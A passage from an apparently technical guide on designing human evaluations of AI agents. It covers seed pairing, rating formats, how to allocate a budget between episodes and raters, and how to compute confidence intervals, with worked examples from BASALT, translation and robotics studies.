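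Judgements of steps can also depend on how an agent presents its work. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), people ranked GPT Researcher's reports above those of two other research agents, but upvoted its steps least often. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that GPT Researcher displayed short, abstract messages about its steps, while another agent showed its reasoning and actions in detail. A team that cares about the finished report should have people judge the report, and use step ratings to find where an agent goes wrong. Raters who judge whole episodes, however, may give too much weight to the end. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of earlier ones.

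### Pairing episodes by seed

To see how much BASALT's shared seeds can save, suppose raters score $n$ episodes of each agent. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_A-\bar y_B)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two agents' scores on the same seed. If the agents play on different seeds, $\rho$ is zero. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance, and so the number of episodes needed, by $1-\rho$.

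Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and agent A scores five points higher than agent B on average. With different seeds, 80% power takes 252 episodes per agent. With shared seeds, it takes 126 if the correlation between the two agents' scores is 0.5, and 201 if it is 0.2. Sharing seeds increases the number of episodes needed if the correlation is negative, as it could be if starting beside a lake helped one agent and hindered the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same condition for simulated economies.

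A shared seed also has less effect once two runs diverge. In many simulators, one stream of random numbers drives every event, so a single extra draw in one run changes all the later events in that run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compared runs of a health simulation with and without a treatment. Runs with the same seed were more alike when the treatment reached 10% of people than when it reached 90%. Keeping the random numbers for different events separate made the runs even more alike. Shared seeds will therefore probably help less in comparisons of agents that behave very differently, especially in long episodes. A small pilot with both agents on the same seeds gives a rough estimate of the correlation.

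### Scores or choices

A rater who only chooses the better episode does not record how much better it was. The next table continues the example above, with a five-point difference and a correlation of 0.5 on shared seeds. It assumes normally distributed scores, no draws, and one rater judging both episodes in a pair.

| What the rater does | Pairs needed, different seeds | Pairs needed, same seed |
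|---|---|---|
| Scores both episodes | 252 | 126 |
| Chooses the better one | 397 | 200 |

Asking raters to choose between two episodes takes nearly 60% more pairs than asking them to score each one. The advantage of scoring shrinks if different people score the two episodes, because a rater's severity cancels only when the same person scores both. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of ten points, scoring episodes from the same seed takes 189 pairs instead of 126.

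Robot evaluations suggest that scores don't capture everything raters care about, contrary to another of the table's assumptions. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran 612 comparisons of robot control programs at seven universities. Evaluators ran two programs from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which was which, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which they preferred. In 11% of comparisons the preference did not match the scores, often because the scores were equal. In one case both robots finished the task, but one dropped a computer mouse and had to pick it up again. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, which takes little extra work once the evaluator has watched both episodes. Recording only success or failure loses even more information, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) argues for robots.

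Milani and colleagues prefer comparisons for BASALT because it is hard to score an agent that only partly completes a task. Dialogue research partly supports this choice. Li and colleagues compared their side-by-side method with ratings from earlier papers. On one dialogue task, 8 of 10 pairs differed significantly with side-by-side choices and 6 with ratings. On another, 5 of 9 pairs differed significantly with ratings, while side-by-side choices gave 9 with self-chats but only 3 with conversations between people and models. The ratings came from separate studies with their own sample sizes, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the format.

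Self-chats can also change which model raters prefer. A Hugging Face model beat a simpler baseline in 55% of comparisons when both talked to people, but in only 26% when each talked to itself, because the Hugging Face model's self-chats quickly degenerated. Episodes that cost less to collect are useful only if they preserve the difference the team wants to measure.

#### Treating ratings as numbers

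Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 2 to 3 may matter more than the step from 4 to 5. Suppose agent A gets a 3 on every seed, while agent B gets a 5 on half of them and a 2 on the rest. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, though each agent wins half the comparisons. If a 3 means a usable house and a 2 means an unusable one, many users would prefer A. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows more generally that averaging such ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems.

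Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether averaging ordinal ratings is acceptable, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). Defenders of averaging consider the usual methods robust enough. The paper favours ordinal regression, which treats each answer as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where the boundaries lie, without assuming that the scores are equally spaced. But no regression can establish how much worse an unusable house is than a plain one. Publishing how often each agent received each score lets readers judge that themselves.

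A scale also loses power when most answers are at one end. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, ranking summaries was more reliable than scoring them when raters judged coherence, but not when they judged repetition, where most scores were the maximum of 7.

### Wording, order and screening

Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings on pairs of conversations in which a human speaker should clearly beat a weak chatbot. Agreement was 86.7% when they asked which speaker was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, and 69.6% when they asked which was "more boring to talk to". If those were win rates, the second wording would need about four times as many comparisons. But with only about 20 answers per wording, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and the best of several wordings will tend to look better than it is.

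Randomising which agent appears on the left keeps a preference for one side from being mistaken for a preference for one agent. Suppose raters choose the left video 55% of the time when two agents are equal. If one agent is always on the left, a study of 783 comparisons has an 80% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and a larger study has an even higher chance. Randomising removes this bias, but the study still needs more comparisons. If 10% of answers are "left" regardless of the videos, randomising splits them about evenly between the agents, so a 60% win rate falls to 59% and the study needs 240 comparisons instead of 194. Li and colleagues checked for a side preference by showing the same model on both sides, and the results were close to 50–50.

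Careless answers reduce power in the same way. If 20% of answers are guesses, a 60% win rate falls to 58% and the study needs 305 comparisons. If the team can identify and discard the guesses, it needs to collect only 243. A qualification test before the study can save the team from paying for most of the guesses. When guessing is rare, however, screening can increase the number of comparisons needed. With 5% guesses, a study needs 216 comparisons without screening, but 227 with a screen that removes all the guesses and also rejects one careful answer in ten.

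Studies commonly check raters by giving them practice questions with known answers or by requiring them to explain their choices. Smith and colleagues' workers had two tries at four practice pairs, in which they had to pick the clearly better reply. BASALT required written justifications of at least 100 characters, and *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports more accurate annotations of robot videos when evaluators had to justify their choices. Milani and colleagues also suggest including an agent that acts at random. It should do badly on every question except which player did the least harm; otherwise, the answers are suspect.

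Training raters makes more sense when each judgement takes a long time. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers each trained for two hours before comparing plans and code for testing agents, and spent an average of 68 minutes per case. The training took less time than judging two cases, whereas in BASALT two hours was enough for about 23 answers. The study had 40 pairs, enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 72%. Detecting a win rate of 60% would take 194 pairs and about 220 hours.

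## Dividing a budget between episodes and raters

A team that needs about 200 comparisons of two agents could record 200 pairs of episodes and have one rater judge each pair, or record 20 pairs and have ten raters judge each. Twenty pairs are cheaper to record, but if agent A happens to start one episode facing a cave, that luck affects ten judgements instead of one. The best division depends on how much episodes and judgements vary and what each costs. For agents that run cheaply in simulation, using one rater per pair is usually best.

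### The best number of raters per pair

Suppose the team records $E$ pairs, with both agents on the same seed in each pair, and hires $k$ new raters for every pair. Let $V_{\text{judgement}}$ be the variance between raters' answers about the same pair, counting a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0. Let $V_{\text{episode}}$ be the variance between pairs in the share of all possible raters who would choose A. The variance of A's observed win rate is then

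$$\frac{V_{\text{episode}}}{E}+\frac{V_{\text{judgement}}}{E\,k}$$

Extra raters on the same pairs shrink only the second term. Extra pairs shrink both, because every new pair brings new raters with it.

Both variances can be calculated from how often two raters disagree about the same pair. $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is half the disagreement rate, and the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.25 for closely matched agents. If raters disagree 40% of the time, $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is 0.20 and $V_{\text{episode}}$ is 0.05. The standard error is then 3.5 points for 200 pairs with one rater each and 5.9 points for 20 pairs with ten raters each. The 200 judgements of 20 pairs provide only as much information as 71 independent judgements.

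To bring in money, let $c_{\text{episode}}$ be the cost of recording a pair and $c_{\text{judgement}}$ the cost of one judgement. The study costs $E(c_{\text{episode}}+k\,c_{\text{judgement}})$, so a budget $C$ pays for $C/(c_{\text{episode}}+k\,c_{\text{judgement}})$ pairs. Putting this number of pairs into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(V_{\text{episode}}+\frac{V_{\text{judgement}}}{k}\right)\left(c_{\text{episode}}+k\,c_{\text{judgement}}\right)$$

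When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on $k$. One is $k\,V_{\text{episode}}\,c_{\text{judgement}}$, which grows with $k$, and the other is $V_{\text{judgement}}\,c_{\text{episode}}/k$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{episode}}}{c_{\text{judgement}}}\times\frac{V_{\text{judgement}}}{V_{\text{episode}}}}$$

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a team that gets more money should buy more pairs and keep the same number of raters on each. Each pair needs at least one rater, even when the formula gives a smaller value. One rater per pair is better than two whenever the product under the square root is less than 2.

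The next table applies the formula to four kinds of study. The $4.87 is the price of a valid BASALT comparison, and the other costs and the variance ratios are illustrative.

| Study | Cost of a pair | Cost of a judgement | $V_{\text{judgement}}/V_{\text{episode}}$ | Formula | Best $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agents in simulation | $0.20 | $4.87 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Coding agents, senior engineers as raters | $5 | $100 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
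| Robots in a laboratory | $40 | $2.50 | 4 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Doctors try both agents, other doctors read the transcripts | $300 | $30 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |

Expensive episodes favour more raters, while expensive raters favour fewer. With $3,000 for the robot study, the team could divide the money like this:

| Raters per pair | Pairs | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 6.0 points |
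| 4 | 60 | 240 | 4.1 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 33 | 660 | 4.3 points |

Four raters do almost as well as eight. In general, using half or twice the best number of raters raises the cost of reaching a given precision by at most 12.5%. A rough estimate of the variances is therefore good enough, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of ten.

### When the same raters judge many pairs

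The formula assumes new raters for every pair, but most studies have a panel whose members judge many pairs and bring the same tastes to each one. Let $V_{\text{rater}}$ be the variance between raters in the win rate that each would give A over many episodes. If $R$ raters share the work equally, the variance becomes

$$\frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{R}+\frac{V_{\text{episode}}}{E}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{E\,k}$$

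where $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains of $V_{\text{judgement}}$ after taking out $V_{\text{rater}}$. The first term stays the same however many episodes the team adds.

Suppose A's true win rate is 60% and varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of raters would give A a win rate between 50% and 70%. $V_{\text{rater}}$ is then 0.01. With a panel of four, the standard error can't fall below five points. The true win rate is then two standard errors above 50%, so the study has about 50% power even with unlimited episodes. The next table shows how many decisive comparisons the team needs for 80% power, with one rater per pair.

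| Raters in the panel | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 9,400 |
| 10 | About 870 |
| 20 | 310 |
| 50 | 224 |
| A new rater for every comparison | 196 |

Going from 10 raters to 20 saves 560 comparisons, while going from 50 to unlimited raters saves fewer than 30. These numbers are slightly too low for small panels, because a team with eight raters also has trouble measuring how much raters differ. The problem doesn't arise if the team only cares what these particular raters think. For example, a company whose three designers will choose between two agents doesn't need to generalise to other designers.

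A panel of raters with unequal workloads is only as precise as a smaller panel with equal workloads. If rater $r$ gives a share $w_r$ of the answers, the equivalent smaller panel has $1/\sum w_r^2$ raters. Milani and colleagues report that the busiest of the 65 raters in BASALT 2022 gave 10% of the answers. If the ten busiest had split half of the answers equally, and the other 55 had split the rest equally, the panel would have been as precise as about 34 raters with equal workloads.

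Recruiting and training more raters costs money, and the best number of judgements per rater follows from the same calculation as the best number of raters per pair:

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{rater}}}{c_{\text{judgement}}}\times\frac{V_{\text{other}}}{V_{\text{rater}}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{rater}}$ is the cost of adding a rater, and $V_{\text{other}}$ is all the variance except $V_{\text{rater}}$. In this example, $V_{\text{other}}$ is 0.24. If each rater needs two hours of training and each judgement takes five minutes, the best plan is about 24 judgements per rater. If a ten-minute quiz is enough instead of the training, the best plan is about seven judgements per rater.

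### How BASALT 2022 divided its judgements

The organisers collected 3,049 valid answers about 17 agents. Each answer involves two agents, so an average agent appeared about 359 times, or 90 times per task. The published counts for each task give the following averages:

| Task | Answers | Appearances per agent | Judgements per video, 10 seeds | Judgements per video, 11 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
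| Cave | 722 | 85 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 80 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 108 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| House | 731 | 86 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

The table has two columns for seeds because the published descriptions differ. The competition report mentions 10 evaluation seeds, while the dataset paper by Milani and colleagues lists 11 for each task. Both columns assume one video per agent and seed. If there were 10 seeds, raters judged each video about nine times on average.

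Some agents appeared more often because the organisers chose pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings. The 15 pairings among six prominent agents (the top two teams, two baselines and two human players) received 394 answers, or about 26 each, compared with 22 for the other pairings. The released data include the videos behind every answer, so anyone can count the answers for each pairing.

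Each task had 1,360 possible pairs of videos (136 pairings on 10 seeds) and at most 914 answers, so the nine judgements of a video came mostly from comparisons with different opponents. If an agent was lucky in one of its ten videos, though, that luck still affected about nine of its results. For an agent's overall score, $V_{\text{episode}}$ is the variance between its own videos, and $V_{\text{judgement}}$ includes the opponent's luck.

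If $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is four times $V_{\text{episode}}$, the variance of an average over ten videos with nine judgements each is $V_{\text{episode}}(1/10+4/90)$, or $0.144\,V_{\text{episode}}$. With 90 videos and one judgement each, it is $V_{\text{episode}}(1+4)/90$, or $0.056\,V_{\text{episode}}$. The second design's standard error is 38% smaller, although both designs use 90 judgements. Judging 35 videos once each would have been as informative as judging ten videos nine times each. These calculations treat an agent's score as a simple average, whereas TrueSkill also adjusts for the strength of its opponents.

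The ratio of four is an assumption, and the saving depends on it. If the two variances are equal, 90 videos reduce the standard error by 55%. If $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is 20 times as large as the other variance, 90 videos reduce it by only 15%. More videos help in every case, as long as recording them costs little.

Recording them would have been cheap for the AI agents. The time limits for the four tasks add up to 25 minutes, so 90 attempts at each task take at most 37.5 hours per agent, or about 560 hours for the 15 automated agents. If an hour of simulation costs a dollar, that is $560, compared with nearly $15,000 for the judging. The two human players would each have had to play for about 16 hours, based on the average length of the recorded demonstrations. At the $20 an hour that the organisers paid for those demonstrations, this would have added about $330 per player.

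Using fewer seeds saves the organisers time, since they had promised to pick seeds with suitable animals near the village, and checking 90 worlds takes longer than checking ten. A short fixed list also makes it easy for other researchers to run a new agent in the same worlds and compare it with the stored videos. Those researchers could still use a longer list, since raters don't need to watch every video of every agent.

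### New seeds or repeated runs

A team can add an episode by using a new seed or by running the agent again on an old one. $V_{\text{episode}}$ includes both variation between seeds, since some suit the agent better than others, and variation between runs on the same seed. Repeated runs on the same seed average out only the second part, whereas new seeds average out both.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* contains data for separating luck from lasting differences between tasks. It tested 12 combinations of a language model, the software that turns it into an agent, and a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Each combination tried to fix the same 500 software bugs ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total, and automated tests checked the results. One agent, DeepSWE-preview running in R2E-Gym, fixed 34.4% of the bugs on average, with a standard deviation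 of 1.5 points between runs. If it had had a 34.4% chance of fixing every bug, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. The variance between runs was therefore about half what equal chances would produce, so roughly half the variation in single attempts came from luck and half from lasting differences between bugs.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives luck shares from less than a quarter to more than nine tenths, with a middle value of about half. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of this range is noise. But luck had a large effect even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to always choose the most likely token (a word or part of a word). In one case, two runs began with 93 identical tokens, but the agents then searched for the faulty code in different places, and only one fixed the bug.

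If each new task costs $c_{\text{task}}$ to prepare and each run costs $c_{\text{run}}$, including judging, the best number of runs per task is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\times\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{V_{\text{task}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs of the same task and $V_{\text{task}}$ the variance between tasks. With equal variances, three runs per task are best if preparing a task costs nine times as much as a run. A Minecraft seed costs almost nothing to prepare, so one run on each new seed is best. Repeated runs are also a poor use of money for a very consistent agent. GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all five attempts at 48 of the 50 computer-use tasks described earlier, so four of every five attempts added almost nothing to the estimate of its average.

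When two agents attempt the same tasks, $V_{\text{task}}$ reflects only how much particular tasks favor one agent over the other. Luck therefore makes up a larger share of the variance in a comparison than in one agent's score, so repeated runs are somewhat more useful.

### Reliable scores for single episodes

Some studies need an accurate score for every episode, for example to pick the best of several runs or to train a program that predicts human ratings. These studies need several raters per episode even when new episodes are free.

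Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, asked 14 AI models to turn unfinished shapes into original drawings, using drawing tools over many steps. They wanted reliable creativity ratings for every drawing. Reliability here means the share of the variance in average ratings that comes from real differences between drawings. With one rater it is $\rho_1=V_{\text{episode}}/(V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{judgement}})$, which is also the expected correlation between two raters' scores. With $k$ raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

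$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

A reliability of 0.75 requires the judgement variance left after averaging over $k$ raters, $V_{\text{judgement}}/k$, to be at most a third of $V_{\text{episode}}$. The smallest sufficient number of raters is therefore $3(1-\rho_1)/\rho_1$, rounded up.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender estimated $\rho_1$ in a pilot with 30 drawings. The estimate for creativity was 0.33, which would require seven raters. They instead used the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, 0.21, which requires 12. For a second question, whether the drawing showed something recognisable, the lower end was 0.29, which requires eight. They therefore used 12 raters for both questions. They had capped the number at 25.

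Using the lower end turned out to be wise. The 12 ratings in the main study had a reliability of 0.80, which corresponds to a $\rho_1$ of 0.25. At that value, seven raters would have given only 0.70, below the target.

Comparing models may take fewer ratings if there are more drawings and fewer raters per drawing. Each model made 150 drawings, and twelve people rated each one, so each model received 1,800 creativity ratings. A $\rho_1$ of 0.25 means that $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is three times $V_{\text{episode}}$. At that ratio, 480 drawings with one rating each would have measured a model's average as precisely. The real saving in ratings would be smaller, because this $\rho_1$ includes differences between models as well as between drawings by the same model, and only the latter make a model's average uncertain. If $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is ten times $V_{\text{episode}}$ within a model, the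 same precision takes 900 drawings with one rating each, which is still half as many ratings.

Using 12 raters per drawing could still make sense if a drawing costs much more than a rating. Rating a drawing takes seconds, while making one takes a model several rounds of tool use. If a drawing costs ten times as much as a rating and the variance ratio is ten, the best number of raters per drawing is ten. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also used the ratings to train an automatic scorer, which benefits from accurate scores for individual drawings.

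Raters can disagree about single episodes and still agree about which agents are better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators to mark errors in machine translations. It measured how similarly two translators ranked the translation systems, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When rankings were based on single documents, agreement was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. When they were based on all the documents that two translators shared, agreement rose to 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese, so the language pair with less agreement on single documents had more agreement overall.

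### Why studies disagree about raters per item

Some researchers recommend far more raters per item than the formula for win rates gives. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that studies often need more than ten, while Riley and colleagues recommend one. The two groups disagree mainly because they want to estimate different things.

#### Average scores

Riley and colleagues ranked 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems by average score. Three translators had rated every document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by sampling from the ratings. They then measured the stable ranking probability, which is how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when $n$ documents were rated once each than when half as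 many were rated twice.

For any average, rating $n$ documents once each gives a variance of $(V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{judgement}})/n$, while rating half as many twice each gives $(2V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{judgement}})/n$. One rating per document is therefore always better if documents cost nothing.

Stable ranking probability is a flawed measure because it gives a perfect score to a study that finds no significant differences, which leaves the second study nothing to contradict. But Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen measures, including ordinary correlations between scores, and all led to the same recommendations. A more important limit is that they compared only one rating with two, using trained professionals. Crowdworkers might have a higher $V_{\text{judgement}}$, which would reduce the advantage of one rating but not reverse it.

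Riley and colleagues also tested how to assign translations to raters. Having the same rater score all systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with no such rule, because the rater's severity then largely cancels, as it does in a side-by-side comparison. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads did better for English–Chinese, perhaps because those raters agreed so well on the overall order of the systems. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training.

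#### Distance from human opinion

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied models that imitate human ratings, for example of how toxic a comment is. They fitted a simulator to real ratings and used it to generate three sets of ratings: one from humans, one from a model A that matched the human distribution perfectly, and one from a model B with added errors. They then tested how easily they could detect that A was better when they divided a fixed number of ratings across items in different ways.

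One measure was the distance between a model's average answer and the average human rating for each item. With this measure, more ratings per item gave stronger evidence, up to about 100, and even a study with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. Another measure counted the items on which each model was closer to the human average, and for that one, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

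Distances need many ratings because they are sensitive to noise. Suppose human ratings of an item and the answers of models A and B each have a standard deviation of 1. A's answers have the same average as the human ratings, while B's are 0.3 too high. With one human rating and one answer from each model, the average distance from the human rating is 1.13 for A and 1.15 for B. Nearly all of this distance is noise, which doesn't cancel out over many items because distances are never negative. Averaging 25 ratings and 25 answers from each model per item reduces the distances to 0.23 and 0.34, which makes B's error much easier to see. With 2,500 ratings in total, the difference between the two distances is about one standard error with one rating per item and about four with 25.

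A win rate avoids this problem because its expected value is the same with one rater per pair as with 25, and errors in either direction cancel out as the number of pairs grows. In the example, a plain comparison of A's and B's average answers would show a difference of 0.3, about ten standard errors, under either division of the budget.

#### Majority labels and the spread of opinion

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to ratings in categories. They used five sets of real labels and tried up to 500 ratings per item, with totals from 100 to 50,000. Their measures included how often a model's most common answer matched the most common human label and how closely the full distribution of its answers matched the human one.

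When models were scored on matching the most common label, one or two ratings per item gave the strongest evidence in four of the five datasets, and 100 was best in the fifth, which had 12 categories. When they were scored on matching the full distribution, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per item. These figures apply to the smallest total number of ratings that could separate the models on each measure, which was between 250 and 2,500.

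The next table shows how often the better model came out ahead in one set of simulations, based on comments that people had labelled toxic or not. Each simulated study had 2,500 ratings.

| Ratings per item | Items | Better model ahead, most common label | Better model ahead, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
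| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For the most common label, spending the ratings on fewer items made the study much worse, though part of the decline comes from ties, which are common with only ten items. For the full distribution, one rating per item did about as well as 250, and numbers in between did worse. Even for this measure, advice to use more than ten raters therefore depends on the criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest evidence, the best number for the full distribution fell to between one and eight ratings per item. But a narrow interval doesn't guarantee high power, because the difference between the models may also be smaller with few ratings per item.

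Teams comparing agents sometimes take a majority vote on each pair and then count the pairs each agent won, which makes the difference look larger. If 60% of raters prefer A on every pair, A wins a nine-person vote 73% of the time. The study then needs only 34 pairs for 80% power, but those pairs require 306 judgements, compared with 194 when one rater judges each pair. The disadvantage of voting is even greater if pairs also differ from each other.

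#### Assumptions in the simulations

Three features of these simulations limit their use in planning a comparison of agents. First, both models gave as many answers to an item as the human raters did, so adding ratings also averaged out the models' randomness. Having more people rate a recorded episode doesn't average out the agent's randomness, because the agent isn't run again.

The simulated model B was also worse by design, with errors added throughout the items. Real agents may each do better on some seeds, and a study with few seeds can easily include an unrepresentative mix of them. Using few items is therefore probably riskier in practice than in the simulations.

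Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, without modelling which rater gave which answer. Their results therefore don't include $V_{\text{rater}}$, and a team that collects 100 ratings per item from the same 100 people would have less information than the simulation suggests. Pandita and colleagues say they did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because this was beyond their budget.

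The translation data and the variance formula are the better guide for comparing agents by win rate or average score. The simulations are more relevant to testing whether an agent reproduces the range of human opinion.

### From a pilot to an allocation

The following procedure applies to two agents and decisive comparisons. It uses the robot study from the first table as an example.

1. **Run a pilot with two raters per pair.** Sixty pairs and 120 judgements are enough for a rough estimate. It is best to use as many different raters as possible and the same kind of people as in the main study.

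2. **Estimate the two variances.** Suppose the two raters disagree on 40% of pairs and A wins 55% of all judgements. $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is half of 0.40, or 0.20. The total variance is $0.55\times0.45$, or about 0.25, which leaves about 0.05 for $V_{\text{episode}}$. With scores instead of choices, $V_{\text{judgement}}$ is half the average squared difference between the two raters' scores.

3. **Calculate the number of raters per pair.** At $40 per pair and $2.50 per judgement, the formula gives eight. The 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 28% to 52%, so the variance ratio could be as low as 1.3, which would make four or five raters best. Using eight in that case costs less than 12.5% extra. If raters disagree about half the time, the estimate of $V_{\text{episode}}$ can be zero or negative and the formula has no useful answer. The team then needs a larger pilot or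 an upper limit on $k$, such as the 25 in PainterBench.

4. **Choose the size of the panel.** A pilot this small can't measure $V_{\text{rater}}$ well. A rater who gives ten answers has a win rate with a standard error of about 16 points, which hides a real standard deviation of 10 points. It is safer to assume a value such as 0.01 and hire enough raters to make $V_{\text{rater}}/R$ small. With 40 raters it is 0.00025.

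5. **Calculate the number of pairs.** For 80% power to detect a 60% win rate, the standard error has to be at most 10 points divided by 2.8, or 3.6 points. The number of pairs is

$$E=\frac{V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{rest}}/k}{\text{SE}^2-V_{\text{rater}}/R}$$

With $V_{\text{rest}}$ at 0.19 and eight raters per pair, the team needs 72 pairs and 576 judgements, which cost $4,320. With one rater per pair, it would need 234 pairs and nearly $10,000. At the simulated game's costs, 234 pairs with one rater each would cost about $1,200, less than the $2,800 or so for 72 pairs with eight raters each.

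6. **Allow for draws and discarded answers, and assign the work evenly.** The team divides the number of judgements by the share it expects to be valid and decisive, as before. It spreads the extra judgements over new pairs if episodes are cheap, and gives each rater about the same number of pairs.

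## Computing confidence intervals when raters and episodes recur

The right way to compute a confidence interval depends on how the team collected its judgements. A simple formula is enough if every comparison comes from a new rater on a new episode. But if 20 raters all judge the same 20 pairs of episodes, that formula can give an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

### Independent comparisons

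Suppose agent A wins 14 of 20 independent decisive comparisons. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 70% gives an interval from 50% to 90%. This normal interval uses the standard error that a true win rate of 70% would produce, although the true rate is unknown. The Wilson interval instead contains every win rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$:

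$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$, with $z=1.96$, gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 wins in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%.

The normal and Wilson intervals differ most when one agent wins nearly every comparison. If A wins 19 of 20, the normal interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. If A wins all 20, the normal interval has zero width because the estimated standard error is zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. If A's true win rate is 90%, it wins all 20 comparisons 12% of the time, and the normal interval contains the true rate in only 88% of studies, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

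Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with 3 to 100 questions and true success rates between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well at every size. For 14 wins in 20, both intervals run from 48% to 85%. An ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, did poorly in small studies, partly because resampling 20 wins in 20 always gives 20 wins, so the interval has zero width.

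### What repeated raters and episodes do to the interval

The Wilson interval still assumes independent comparisons. The design effect from the earlier conversation example, $1+(m-1)\rho$, also applies when each rater gives several answers. Here $m$ is the number of answers per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same rater.

The 65 raters in BASALT 2022 gave 3,049 valid answers, or about 47 each. If we assume that $\rho$ is 0.02, the design effect is 1.92, and the answers carry as much information as about 1,590 independent ones. For two closely matched agents, a $\rho$ of 0.02 means that raters' true win rates for A have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the standard deviation is ten points, $\rho$ is 0.04 and the equivalent number of independent answers falls to about 1,075. Researchers could estimate $\rho$ from the responses that Milani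 and colleagues released. The calculation above treats all 3,049 answers as evidence about a single average, but they cover 17 agents and four tasks. For one pair of agents, $m$ is the number of answers each rater gave about that pair, which is much smaller.

A small correlation can greatly increase the variance if the same rater gives many answers. With 500 answers per rater, a $\rho$ of 0.02 multiplies the variance by 11. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) give the same warning in *Cluster-Robust Inference* about economic data, where the groups might be schools or villages.

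Unequal workloads make the problem worse. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, derive the variance of an average when two factors recur, such as raters and episodes:

$$\frac{\nu_{\text{rater}}V_{\text{rater}}+\nu_{\text{episode}}V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{rest}}}{N},\qquad \nu_{\text{rater}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_r n_r^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgements, $n_r$ is the number from rater $r$, and $\nu_{\text{episode}}$ is the same sum over episodes. With equal workloads, $\nu_{\text{rater}}$ is the number of judgements per rater, or about 47 in BASALT. In the earlier example, where ten of the 65 raters give half of the judgements, $\nu_{\text{rater}}$ is about 90. With $\rho$ still at 0.02, the 3,049 judgements would be equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones.

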